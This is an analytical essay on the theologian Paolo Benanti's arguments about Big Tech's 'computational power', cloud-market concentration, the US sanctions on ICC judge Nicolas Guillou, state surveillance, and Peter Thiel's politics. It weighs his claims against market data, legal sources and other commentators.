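# Paolo Benanti on Big Tech power, digital sovereignty and the concentration of AI

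## Who is Paolo Benanti, and what does he mean by computational power?

Paolo Benanti is an Italian Franciscan friar and moral theologian who writes on the ethics of technology. Born in Rome in 1973, he trained in engineering before he studied philosophy and ethics. He taught at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome and now teaches moral philosophy at Luiss, also in Rome, and ethics of technology at Seattle University. He has served on the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, chairs the Italian government's commission on AI in publishing and journalism, and advised Pope Francis. In *Non si vede ma è ovunque*, a review for the newspaper Corriere della Sera, Gaggi (2026) points out that Benanti has met the heads of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Palantir through these posts.

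In *La nuova logica del dominio* ("The New Logic of Domination"), published by Laterza in spring 2026, Benanti argues that a handful of technology companies have acquired a new kind of power over what people know and decide, which he calls computational power. He had already made much of this argument in *The Time is Out of Joint*, a lecture at the Mediterranean University of Reggio Calabria on 11 November 2025 (Benanti, 2025). The lecture is probably part of the book's manuscript, because a footnote refers to a "chapter" on the creeds of Silicon Valley, and Gaggi quotes a passage from the book that repeats, in nearly the same words, the lecture's remark that platforms organise people's "social immaturity". It is therefore a better guide to Benanti's own wording where reviewers paraphrase the book.

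In the lecture, Benanti first uses "computational power" to mean a computer's capacity to carry out complex calculations. He then says that this capacity translates directly into social control. The rest of his argument has to support that claim, since a weather service can own enormous computers without controlling anyone. He means computing combined with ownership. The same few companies run the app stores, operating systems and cloud services, and they set technical standards to which everyone else must build. They can also filter, amplify or suppress what people see. This power works through data, algorithms and networks, by prediction and persuasion more than by command. It needs no decrees or armies, according to a notice of the book in the reading column *Consigli di lettura* (April 2026).

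### Power without a visible holder

Power used to be visibly held by a monarch, a state or an institution. Computational power, in a sentence that Gaggi quotes from the book, is "a disembodied yet omnipresent force", and it resides in a network or an algorithm. Benanti draws on three thinkers to reach this idea. The account of how he connects them comes from a reviewer, Maffettone (2026), in *L'eterna lotta tra etica e potere*, though the lecture uses the same vocabulary.

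Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian, wrote that discipline happens in particular places, such as the factory, the prison and the psychiatric hospital, where an overseer watches people and drills their bodies into a routine. Gilles Deleuze, Foucault's contemporary, thought that discipline was giving way to control, which isn't confined to such places and follows people everywhere. An example that Benanti borrows from the writer Adam Greenfield illustrates this kind of control. An insurer offers a discount to customers who can show high levels of physical activity. Nobody orders them to run or makes them go to a gym, but the discount could easily become a penalty for anyone who keeps such data private.

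The third thinker is the philosopher Byung-Chul Han. In *Infocrazia*, Han (2023) defines an "information regime" as a form of domination in which information, spread by algorithms and AI, decisively shapes social, economic and political life. While the disciplined worker had to be docile, people under the information regime believe they are free and creative, and they give away data as they express themselves. Unlike the inmate of Foucault's model prison, who sat alone in a cell and left no digital traces, someone with a phone talks to everybody and leaves traces all day. In a passage that the Italian magazine Doppiozero quotes, Han concludes that domination is complete when freedom and surveillance coincide.

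Benanti's view is only partly compatible with Han's. Han holds that access to information, rather than ownership of the means of production, now decides who has power. Benanti's complaint is about ownership. In the lecture he says that one company, or a small handful, monopolises key points of the supply chain, and that this settles who can build AI and who profits from it. "Disembodied" therefore needs some qualification. It may be hard to see this power being exercised, but its holders have head offices and share registers, and Maffettone himself reports that the book places the government of this power in a few locations in the United States and China. This matters politically because a parliament can hold the people in charge to account only if it can find them.

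### From the mainframe to the cloud

Benanti (2024), in an article for the Catholic daily Avvenire, recalls that transistors and integrated circuits made computers smaller and cheaper in the 1950s and 1960s, but computing power stayed inside mainframes, which were large central machines. The makers of the personal computer, who had absorbed the Californian counterculture's contempt for central authority, wanted to distribute that power. Benanti dates the end of this democratisation to the arrival of the smartphone in the late 2000s. The smartphone put a computer in every pocket but made it depend on a network that the phone's owner does not control. AI services take this further, because users can now hardly tell which tasks run on the phone and which run in the cloud. Benanti fears that democracy, now that so much of it passes through computers, will become an "oligarchy of the cloud".

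Gaggi finds the same story in the book and calls it a paradox. Companies that boasted of having freed computing from IBM, the maker of the dominant mainframes, now take part in a deeper concentration of power than IBM's. The mainframes handled the operations of firms and governments. Today's platforms, in the words Gaggi quotes from the book, control "fundamental aspects of the daily life of billions of people". (A platform here is a digital service through which other people and firms must pass to communicate, trade or publish, and whose owner sets the rules.)

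In the lecture, Benanti tells a parallel story about knowledge. The American essayist David Weinberger, in *Everything Is Miscellaneous* (2007), described three ways of ordering things. Books sit on shelves, each in one place. Card catalogues describe where the books are, which allows a little more freedom. Digital files can sit under any number of headings at once, so Weinberger thought that no central authority would decide how to arrange knowledge any longer. Google's PageRank seemed to confirm this, since it ranked a web page by the links that other pages gave it, as if the web were voting. Benanti answers that central authorities came back anyway, and that their power now rests on privately owned algorithms and control of data.

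Benanti's history is a little too neat. By his own figures, about a quarter of the world's population was online in 2010 and nearly 60 per cent in 2020, so access grew greatly in the years when he says democratisation had already ended. But his argument still holds, because many more people use computers even as fewer control the ones that matter.

### From ownership to licence

On 17 July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from its customers' Kindles without warning and refunded 99 cents for each. A third-party publisher had sold the books without holding the rights. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, apologised within a week, and the company promised not to do it again in similar circumstances. Benanti treats this as the model case of how software changes ownership. A printed book stays as it is after it is sold, but a Kindle is useless without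 its software, for which the owner has at most a licence.

He measures the loss against three powers that Roman law gave an owner: to use a thing, to take its fruits, and to dispose of it, even by destroying it. An e-book licence limits the first by fixing the permitted devices or the number of copies. It removes the second by forbidding resale and lending, and it leaves the third with the seller, who can revoke access. Benanti's name for the result is *dominium dimidiatum*, halved ownership. (The formula he cites from the jurist Paulus, on using and enjoying *other people's* things, is in fact the Roman definition of usufruct. It suits a licence rather better than it suits ownership.)

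Maffettone gives the example of a car, writing that under computational capitalism we would buy a licence to use it rather than the object itself. A driver might buy a car whose battery management and driver assistance run on the maker's software. The maker can add self-driving through an update, an example Benanti gives in the lecture, and could later use an update to remove it or charge a monthly fee for it. It could also forbid her to use the feature for a taxi business, so her income from the car would depend on the licence too. When she sells the car, the licence may not transfer to the buyer. Maffettone overstates his case, though, because she still owns the car. Benanti's account of the Kindle, as a thing one owns whose usefulness depends on somebody else's software, is more exact.

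Benanti concedes that nobody has documented another mass deletion of legitimately bought Kindle books since 2009. The Orwell episode is therefore evidence that Amazon can delete customers' books, but poor evidence that it does so habitually. Public anger may have restrained it. Licences also shift power from buyers to makers, but that power might be spread among many companies. Dozens of companies sell cars, for example. The claim that power has become concentrated therefore needs separate evidence.

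### Control of the processes that generate information

Search engines and social networks sort what other people have written, but a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes the answer itself. In the last step of his argument, Benanti says that power no longer comes from controlling information but from controlling the processes that generate it, and that a few private companies set the parameters of those processes. Someone who wanted to know whether a new tax was fair used to get links to newspapers that disagreed, and chose which to open. A chatbot gives her a single answer. Its developer has had a lot of influence over what a balanced answer looks like, and she doesn't see the other answers it could have given. Benanti warns of a "linguistic hegemony", in which a few companies could influence what people know, how they think and how they express their knowledge.

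Benanti takes this up again with Sebastiano Maffettone, the philosopher who reviewed the book. *The Colonization of Judgment* (Benanti and Maffettone, 2026) starts from a thesis of postmodern philosophy, that what counts as legitimate knowledge is ultimately a political question. Technological revolutions rewrite the criteria by which people find knowledge credible, so whoever directs such a revolution gains a say over those criteria. The two philosophers believe that some entrepreneurs, including Peter Thiel, understand this and want it. They take from Hannah Arendt the idea that the faculty of judgement can collapse without any coercion, when data processing quietly replaces deliberation. They call this condition "algorithmic banality" and describe the system as indifferent to thinking rather than wicked, producing answers where people need the ability to frame questions. People would lose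 the capacity to question themselves and to stay uncertain for a while, which Benanti and Maffettone regard as the core of democratic experience.

They offer no evidence that judgement has declined among people who use these systems. They infer the danger from the ambitions of a few men and a general description of the machines, neither of which shows that the systems have had this effect. The lecture includes some figures in a long footnote on TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, but Benanti names none of the studies behind them. One of the most striking is a correlation of 0.57 between symptoms of anxiety in adolescents and behaviour linked to eating disorders. This is weak evidence about a recommendation algorithm's effect on either.

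The essay is also in tension over whether the trouble is indifference or hegemony. People could lose the habit of judging even with well-meaning companies in charge, whereas hegemony implies that someone is exercising control on purpose. Both could be true at once, with owners shaping the models and users ceasing to deliberate, but breaking up the companies would help with hegemony and might do nothing about indifference.

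### How concentrated is this power?

Maffettone writes that what began as a democratisation of information has become the greatest concentration of power in human history. This is his own summary of the book's conclusion, and he does not put the superlative in quotation marks. He is Benanti's colleague at Luiss and co-wrote *Noi e la macchina* (2024) with him. He also wrote the foreword to another of Benanti's books, *L'uomo è un algoritmo?*, according to the Fondazione Pirelli. Gaggi makes the more modest claim that four or five companies dominate AI.

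Figures are easiest to find for the cloud market, because cloud companies rent out the computing that much of AI runs on. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Synergy Research Group's estimates for a market worth $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
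| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

The three leaders together hold 61 per cent, against 62 per cent a year earlier. Economists often summarise such figures with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares, so that a pure monopoly scores 10,000. SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, has 3 per cent, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce have 2 per cent each. With these the sum is

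26² + 19² + 16² + 4² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 2² + 2² = 1,346,

and the remaining small firms add little. The merger guidelines that the US antitrust agencies issued in 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. So the world cloud market is moderately concentrated, and well short of the mainframe business that Gaggi describes as IBM's monopoly. From Europe it looks worse. American providers control more than 70 per cent of the European market and European firms less than 15 per cent, according to CNBC figures that Meneses cites in *Digital Sovereignty Movement Grows as Global Infrastructure Concentrates Under Few Companies*.

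In December 2026 three companies, fewer than Gaggi counts, offer the strongest public AI models: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They compete hard, though. The lead changes within months, and the price of a given level of ability keeps falling. Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, some months behind the best. Newcomers are also entering infrastructure. Haranas reports that SpaceX and Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten for the first time in the third quarter.

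The market is not a settled monopoly, but there are still reasons for concern. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some consolidation to follow. Few users own a computer powerful enough to run the larger open-weight models, so many will end up renting from the same three cloud companies.

Market share is a poor measure of what Benanti is describing, because it only tracks revenue. AI services bring in only about a third of cloud revenue, according to the Synergy data in Monitor's *Prihodki oblačnih storitev dosegli rekordnih 168 milijard dolarjev* (2026), so cloud share is a rough measure even of AI infrastructure, let alone of influence. A company that rents servers to a bank may have no effect on what the bank's customers believe, while a video platform with no cloud business can hold a teenager's attention for hours a day.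 Measuring computational power would require knowing how many people rely on a single service for their news or answers, how hard they would find it to leave, and how much a change in its ranking or training alters what they do. Competition does not settle these questions, since five rival laboratories could all sell models that flatter their users and discourage second thoughts.

Nobody has a common unit for comparing power across the whole of human history. A twentieth-century dictatorship controlled the army, the courts and the newspapers all at once, which no cloud company does. The comparison with IBM is easier to support because it concerns reach. IBM's machines did the accounts of firms and ministries, while today's platforms are involved in how billions of people talk, read and pay. A more direct test of their power would be to see what happens to a person or a public institution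 when one of these companies withdraws its service.

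## Do technology companies now hold powers that belonged to states?

This happened to Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Benanti wrote a book about him, *Il caso Guillou. Storia di un'identità cancellata* ("The Guillou Case: Story of an Erased Identity"), which Silvio Berlusconi Editore published in 2026. The Court prosecutes war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, and has 125 member states, not including the United States. Radio Radicale's *Presentazione del libro* (2026) is a recording of Benanti presenting the book in Naples on 19 October, ten days after the United States extended its sanctions from individual judges to the Court itself.

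### An order from Washington

Guillou began a nine-year term as a judge of the Court in March 2024, according to the International Criminal Court's *Judge Nicolas Guillou*. He had spent three years as a liaison prosecutor at the US Department of Justice. Later in 2024 he was one of the judges who authorised arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, his former defence minister.

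In February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14203. It allows sanctions on foreigners who help the Court investigate, arrest, detain or prosecute a "protected person" without the consent of that person's own country (US State Department, *Imposing Further Sanctions in Response to the ICC's Ongoing Threat*). On 20 August 2025 Secretary of State Rubio applied the order to Guillou, his fellow judge Kimberly Prost and the Court's two deputy prosecutors (Rubio, 2025, *Imposing Further Sanctions In Response To The ICC's Ongoing Threat*). The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control then froze any property they had under US jurisdiction and barred financial dealings with them. It also issued a licence for winding down existing business (JURIST, 2025, *US sanctions on International Criminal Court staff sharpen debate over sovereignty*).

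Some Italian accounts have the dates wrong. The jurist Sabino Cassese, in *L'epoca degli imperi digitali* (2026), puts the warrants in the spring of 2025 and the sanctions on Guillou in May or June. The warrants date from 2024 (Law Society of Ireland, *ICC condemns 'flagrant attack' on independence*, 2025). Cassese may be thinking of an earlier round of sanctions on 5 June 2025, which targeted four other judges, two of them for ruling on the same warrants (Willkie, *United States sanctions four ICC judges*, 2025).

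### What the companies did

Guillou described the effects himself three months later, in Le Monde's *Nicolas Guillou, French ICC judge sanctioned by the US* (2025). Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed his accounts. Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France a few hours after he made it, citing the sanctions. He lost his bank card, because Visa, Mastercard and American Express are all American. Even an order from a European shop could fail if an American courier such as UPS handled the parcel.

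The companies were legally required to do this. *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge's daily life into a nightmare* (Corlin, 2026) reports that Guillou told journalists no American person or company may provide services to anyone on the sanctions list, or receive services from them. He said the ban also covers the companies' foreign subsidiaries. The list has nearly 15,000 names, mostly members of terrorist groups, mafiosi and the leaders of authoritarian regimes. Expedia would have had to cancel the room even if its managers strongly objected to putting a judge on the list.

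European banks had more choice. Guillou told Le Monde that some of them close the accounts of sanctioned people, and Telegrafi's *Trump has targeted the former judge of the Special Court* reports that a French bank with American ties closed his account. Others automatically reject payments to or from anyone on the list. Guillou calls this "over-compliance" and says it happened to some of his colleagues. These banks need dollars and American partners, so they have good reason to be nervous. But a bank that rejects a euro payment between two Europeans is probably doing more than US law requires. In that case a private firm is making the decision, even if only out of fear of the US government.

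Zazoom's *Padre Benanti* (2026), a digest of an article on the Italian news site Quotidiano.net, gives a longer list of what Guillou lost: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google, email and bank transfers through Swift. Some of this may come from Benanti's book. Guillou named none of these services to Le Monde, although he said that other American companies had closed his accounts too. According to The Guardian's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026), it was Prost who lost a Google account. Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, is a Belgian cooperative, so US law does not bind it as it binds Visa.

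Guillou kept working as a judge despite the sanctions, and in September 2026 he spoke at the Law Society of Ireland in Dublin. The Irish Times' *US-sanctioned international court judge urges Ireland to take a stand* (2026) reports his warning there that the European project was in grave danger if fear of tariffs came before the fight against crimes against humanity. He had told the journalists in February that he was 50, had lived through the 1990s and knew how to manage, but that the same sanctions would be "a true civil death" for a 25-year-old whose whole life is online. The erased identity in Benanti's subtitle describes that 25-year-old better than it describes Guillou.

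AFP's *ICC judges sue Trump over 'draconian' sanctions* (2026) reports that three of the sanctioned judges, Prost, Solomy Balungi Bossa of Uganda and Reine Alapini-Gansou of Benin, filed a lawsuit in New York in June. The defendants are Trump and other senior officials, not Amazon or Visa.

### Sanctions on the whole Court

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the Court as an institution. Rubio described the aim as "cutting off their resources and crippling its ability to operate" (Pamuk, Holland and Deutsch, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on International Criminal Court*). Such sanctions usually force banks to close an organisation's accounts, insurers to end its cover and software companies to stop working with it. The Court had spent months preparing. It was moving its office computers from Microsoft's software to open-source equivalents and making new arrangements for banking and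 staff health insurance. Its deputy prosecutor said all investigations and prosecutions would continue.

The sanctions had not taken full effect a month later, because the Treasury had granted temporary exemptions. On 3 November Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the European Commission to activate the EU's blocking statute, a law that counters the effects of foreign sanctions, before the licence expired. So it is too early to say how well the Court can work without American suppliers. Its preparations suggest that some services are much easier to replace than others. An organisation with a budget and some warning can start to move off Microsoft, but Guillou had no warning, and he says American card networks have an almost complete monopoly in Europe.

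### More powerful than states?

The Quotidiano.net headline quotes Benanti as concluding that Big Tech companies are "more powerful than states" and that on these terms the digital world is not freedom. The headline may have sharpened his words, but he has talked in this way before. In an interview published in Portuguese by IHU (2022), a Brazilian Jesuit institute, he compared today's "datalord" to a medieval landlord. The landlord let a peasant work the land in return for half the harvest, and the datalord gives people access to his services and has them cultivate valuable data for him.

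Guillou's case doesn't support the headline. Amazon, Visa and Expedia dropped him because a minister in Washington had put him on a list that made it illegal to keep him as a customer. Any one of them can close an account on its own, as Amazon once deleted Orwell's books from its customers' Kindles, but competing firms do not all drop the same man at the same time unless someone makes them. The feudal comparison may fit the case better than Benanti intends, since a medieval landlord usually had a king above him.

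Guillou's case is also an odd example of computational power, which in Benanti's account works more by prediction and persuasion than by command. Guillou was targeted by a dated command that named him, and no company had to predict what he would do or persuade him of anything.

The companies' nationality did Guillou more harm than their small number, though the small number made things worse because he had so few alternatives. If fifty American firms had shared each of these markets, he would still have lost access to all fifty. A single European company issuing every bank card in Europe would be a worse monopoly than the present one, but Rubio's signature would not have bound it. It might still have given way out of caution, as some banks did.

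Part of Benanti's argument is still right. Without the card networks and booking sites, the order of 20 August would have been only a travel ban and a freeze on whatever Guillou owned in America. Private companies extended its effects to a Frenchman booking a hotel in France. The US government depends on these companies for this reach, though they also need its permission to do business.

### The monitoring state

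In *Sorveglianza digitale*, published in the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore on 26 February, Benanti (2026) describes a partnership of this kind, which he calls the monitoring state. It combines the technical capacity to aggregate data with a political will to control society. He names two companies as its "operating arm": Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition. They connect people's online activity with government and commercial databases, so that an authority can locate someone in real time and profile what they are likely to do next. This is much closer to computational power as he defines it than anything that happened to Guillou, but here the companies are working for governments.

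Benanti argues that such systems arrive during an emergency. His examples are contact tracing in China during the Covid-19 pandemic and the recent crackdown on immigration in the United States. Once the infrastructure is in place and people have got used to it, he writes, its use tends "inexorably" to widen, in liberal democracies as well as under authoritarian governments. He cites no contract and no particular person harmed by these systems, so he warns of the danger more than he demonstrates it.

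Contact tracing went differently in Europe. Roberts (2024), of the Oxford Internet Institute, recalls that Apple and Google released a tool in May 2020 that let tracing apps work across both companies' phones. They designed it so that health authorities could not build a central database of infections. Britain and Germany, which had struggled to develop their own apps, accepted the companies' terms. France found them too restrictive and built its own app. In this case private companies limited what states could find out about their citizens, the reverse of states monitoring citizens. They also decided how elected governments could run a public health measure. This is a better example than Guillou's of companies holding a power that used to belong to states, though even here France could refuse.

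In the article on surveillance, states and platforms work together against the citizen, so "states versus platforms" describes Benanti's view poorly, despite what the headline suggests. His examples all involve infrastructure that people cannot easily do without. Power over those people belongs to whoever can give orders to the infrastructure's owner, who may be the owner's shareholders, a minister or a police force.

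### Cassese and the East India Company

Cassese, a former judge of Italy's Constitutional Court, thinks that public and private power have merged. He begins with the delegation that Trump took on his state visit to China in May 2026. It included Elon Musk, Tim Cook of Apple and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, and also the chief executives of Visa and Mastercard, whose networks had cut Guillou off the year before. About 70 per cent of the business delegation came from the digital or technology economy. Cassese contrasts this with the diplomats, security advisers and officials who used to accompany American presidents. (The contrast is overdrawn. Trump took a large group of executives to Beijing in 2017 too.)

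He lists four features of this mixed power. It begins as an ordinary private business but develops in a "zone of immunity", free of both competition control and regulation. It grows with the help of large public contracts. It performs public functions, such as supplying networks for military use. And it extends one nation's power across the world. Government and companies look after each other's interests, as when Trump asked the European Union to soften its digital rules. Corlin also cites Washington's refusal of a visa to Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner behind the Digital Services Act, which lets Brussels fine the big platforms.

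Cassese's historical precedent is the British East India Company, which Adam Smith attacked in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) as a dangerous fusion of economic and political power. The Company was a private business that had an army, collected taxes and administered territories without adequate public control. Its managers wanted quick profits more than good government, and its officials made their fortunes in India and left without caring what became of the place. Cassese concedes that today's companies are different but says they belong to the same genus.

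Today's technology companies differ greatly from the East India Company, which the Crown created by charter and gave a monopoly. Amazon and Google started out under ordinary commercial law, and neither has an army or can tax anyone. "Immunity" is also too strong a word now. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, list the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act among the laws the EU uses to assert itself over private, mostly foreign, infrastructure.

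Still, the comparison is useful because of what happened next, which Cassese doesn't discuss. Parliament put the Company under a government board in 1784, and in 1858 the Crown took over its rule of India. The British state had taken control, but Indians had no say in it. Similarly, if the American government brought its technology companies fully under control, a judge in The Hague would be no safer, and the next round of sanctions might even be more thorough.

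Cassese thinks part of the problem is inequality between countries. Digital powers of this kind have grown up only in the United States and China. States are supposed to deal with one another as equals, but only these two can use such companies to act far beyond their borders.

### Control and authority

Roberts wants to keep the term "digital sovereignty" for legitimate control over digital systems, which he calls authority, while many writers use it for any effective control, whoever has it. Following the philosopher Luciano Floridi, he defines control as the ability to influence something and correct it when it deviates. For him, control is legitimate only if the people it affects consent to it. This consent can come through what he calls input, when people have a say in decisions or can at least hold the decision-makers to account. It can also rest on output, when the control serves public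 needs.

He then applies this test to the big technology companies and AI. They have a great deal of control, since they decide, for example, what counts as hate speech in a model's answer. Their input legitimacy is weak. People accept the terms and conditions mostly because there is no good alternative or switching costs too much, and this doesn't mean they think the company is entitled to make the rules. Some of those affected are not even customers. When a police force buys software that predicts who will commit a crime, the suspects have no part in the purchase. The companies do better on output legitimacy because their products have helped with education and health care, but Roberts weighs these benefits against discrimination in hiring, lost privacy and disinformation that has contributed to ethnic violence. He concludes that the companies are only "quasi-sovereigns".

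Guillou's case is difficult for this theory. Roberts finds a "legitimacy gap" between companies and states because a state has a social contract with its citizens and a company does not. But the US government, which ordered the companies to cut Guillou off, has no such contract with him either, since he is not an American citizen and cannot vote in American elections. Like the companies, it acted without his consent.

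Rubio accuses the Court of disregarding American sovereignty, and the executive order protects people whose countries never agreed to let the Court try them. But the Court claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory, whatever the suspect's nationality. Each side therefore accuses the other of exercising power over people who never consented to it, and regulating Big Tech would not settle that dispute.

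### Which states keep the upper hand?

Thirty years ago the scholar Susan Strange argued in *The Retreat of the State* that authority was passing from governments to markets. Lucía Bosoer (2026), in *Between retreat and return*, returns to her question and finds that the state shows "no clear signs of retreat". She doesn't play down the companies' power. Governments depend on them for essential infrastructure and sometimes for running public services. Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017, and the EU's diplomatic service opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2022. Nvidia, Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon were each worth between $2.6 trillion and $4.5 trillion in early 2026, more than the GDP of many countries. (That popular comparison means less than it seems to. A company's market value is the price of all the profits that investors expect from it, while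 GDP is what a country produces in a single year.)

Bosoer's main evidence is that governments around the world are claiming digital sovereignty because they have noticed how vulnerable they are. The United States is one of the few that make no such claim, arguably because most of the companies are American and broadly aligned with its government. She also mentions a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in early 2026 over the terms on which the military could use advanced AI, with surveillance and autonomous weapons among the concerns. She takes this as a sign that leading companies may increasingly challenge their home state. It is a modest sign, since a supplier that argues over how its product is used has some bargaining power but is far from governing.

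Srivastava and Bullock also reject the idea that technology companies are replacing states. They expect the two to cooperate and conflict at the same time, as governments try to control AI while using privately owned AI to govern. American export controls on semiconductors show fairly clearly that governments have authority over companies, since the US government can decide where even the most valuable chip companies may sell.

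This evidence is strongest for the United States. Other governments can use laws and fines, or refuse, as France did over contact tracing, but many of them depend on companies that answer to someone else. India wants a "sovereign AI", but Srivastava and Bullock doubt that it can get one. They quote a French government commission, which warned in 2024 that weak control of technology means "a one-way dependence on other countries". The commission was writing about AI, but a year later Guillou found that the same dependence applied to his bank card.

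## What kind of democratic control does he ask for?

Benanti thinks the language people use to discuss technology companies is one obstacle to controlling them. In *Tre nodi da considerare tra emancipazione digitale e difesa dei diritti*, a column for Il Sole 24 Ore of 6 May, Benanti (2026) examines three terms that part of the industry uses to promote its plans: democratisation, decentralisation and freedom of expression. He argues that the industry's use of these terms erodes the democratic institutions they seem to honour. He doesn't think this is accidental, and he argues that the rhetoric works because it puts a radical right-wing ideology into the language of rights and participation.

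### Three words

"Democratisation" used to mean progress towards more representative government, with better institutions, easier voting and secure civil rights. Benanti writes that it now means making something widely available, such as journalism, finance or money, without asking what made it reliable or who answers for it. When people "democratise" journalism by removing professional editors, he expects more propaganda rather than freer information.

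People who praise "decentralisation" seldom say which power they want to distribute, to whom, or who will hold the recipients to account. In practice, Benanti says, power passes to technology companies, software developers and miners (the operators whose computers process cryptocurrency transactions). None of them has a mandate from voters. The word also obscures how few developers make the decisions.

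His third complaint is about free speech. In constitutional law it restrains governments, but he says it has become an absolute principle that restrains anyone who wants to regulate the digital world, including elected parliaments, while private platforms escape any duty to moderate what they carry. The slogan "code is speech" treats a company's conduct like one person's opinion. Citizens then give more power to already dominant companies, believing they are defending their own freedom.

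This last argument contains a slip, because a right that restrains the state has always restrained parliaments, which are part of the state. The First Amendment to the US Constitution begins "Congress shall make no law". Benanti can fairly object to treating the right as absolute and letting very large companies shelter behind it. European law doesn't treat it as absolute. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows states to restrict expression by law where this is necessary in a democratic society, so a European parliament can regulate a platform if the regulation meets that test.

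### A thousand wallets

In the column's only statistic, Benanti writes that a thousand wallet addresses control 40 per cent of all Bitcoin, a concentration far above that of traditional financial markets. He gives no source. Bloomberg Businessweek reported a similar estimate in December 2017, that about 1,000 people held 40 per cent. The economists Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar worked out which addresses belonged together and estimated that the top 1,000 individual investors held about 3 million coins at the end of 2020, roughly 16 per cent of the 18.6 million then in existence. Their estimate is too old to settle the figure for 2026, but it shows how much the share depends on whether one counts addresses or individual investors.

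One Bitcoin address can hold coins for a great many people, because exchanges keep their customers' coins in a few enormous wallets, while one rich investor can use dozens of addresses. The comparison with traditional markets has the same problem. A single company, Cede & Co., is the registered holder of most publicly traded American shares, which it holds for brokers and their clients. If shares were counted the way Benanti counts Bitcoin, Cede & Co. would appear to own most of them.

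The exchange wallets do support his argument in another way. An exchange can freeze the coins it holds for customers, so a currency designed to work without banks now has something very like them. This is a better example of hidden centralisation than the 40 per cent figure.

### What defenders of decentralisation and free speech can answer

Decentralisers offer exit as a mechanism of responsibility, though Benanti says they have none. Maximum Freedom's *The Hive or the Archipelago* recalls the argument of *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), in which James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg predicted that governments would have to treat the people they serve more like customers, because their best taxpayers could leave. Someone cut off from every card network on a government's orders, as Guillou was, also has an obvious use for money that no company can switch off.

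But exit works best for people with portable wealth. Davidson and Rees-Mogg's mechanism depends on the *best* taxpayers, and a pensioner who leaves puts little pressure on a government. Everyone's vote counts the same, so exit can usefully add to public oversight but can't replace it.

Defenders of free speech can point to the origin of "code is speech". In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a munition for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was speech. The principle protected a student against the state, as well as a technology that makes the surveillance Benanti fears more difficult, so a parliament that rejected it altogether would lose something valuable. But publishing a program is very different from ranking the posts that billions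 of people see. Benanti's argument requires only that parliaments be able to regulate ranking, which courts could allow while still protecting publication.

### Peter Thiel's "heresy"

Benanti (2026) had traced similar ideas to Peter Thiel seven weeks before the column, in *L'hérésie américaine*, an essay for the Paris journal Le Grand Continent. He describes Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir and was an early investor in Facebook, as above all a political theologian at the heart of Silicon Valley. The essay came out on 14 March, the day before Thiel began a private lecture series in Rome on the Antichrist.

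Benanti starts from René Girard, the French thinker whose work Thiel came to know at Stanford. Girard held that people want things because other people want them, which makes them rivals and can lead to violence. In passages that the blogger Gene Veith quotes in Patheos' *Peter Thiel's Political & Theological Vision*, Benanti explains how Thiel turned this into a business doctrine. In that doctrine, competition is the commercial form of this violence, so a founder should avoid it by building something unique and holding a monopoly.

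According to Benanti, Thiel understood before many others that power now lies in "control of the means of imitation and connection" rather than of the means of production. The Vatican reporter Sandro Magister quotes this in Diakonos' *Christian or Heretic?* A social network shows its users what their friends like, so whoever owns the network can influence what those users come to want. Facebook did this with personal relationships and LinkedIn with professional ones, while Palantir took data analysis into armies and intelligence services. Benanti calls the resulting computational power "a new sovereignty" and asks how democratic structures can still absorb it.

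Benanti calls Thiel's position a heresy mainly in a political sense. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome* quotes him describing Thiel's whole activity as "a prolonged act of heresy against the liberal consensus". The word comes from the Greek *hairesis*, a choice. According to Termites' *Must We Burn Peter Thiel?* (2026), an anonymous essay written with the help of an AI model, Benanti uses it for a partial truth taken out of context and made absolute. This fits the passages that others quote, in which he accuses Thiel of radicalising things the West values (competition, technology, the individual) until they become arguments against democracy. Benanti reads *The Sovereign Individual* as describing a future in which companies provide even security and only a trace of democratic politics remains.

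Benanti also makes a theological charge against Thiel. Christians expect an end to history that redeems it, whereas Benanti thinks Thiel foresees only another turn in Girard's cycle of violence, which a central power with enough surveillance might manage. Benanti sees Palantir as the tool for this, a machine to detect threats before violence breaks out. Thiel's lectures, however, warn against world government. Bove (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* that they portray the Antichrist as a reassuring administrator who gains control over everyone by promising safety from dangerous technology. Benanti therefore attributes to Thiel a conclusion that Thiel presents as the danger.

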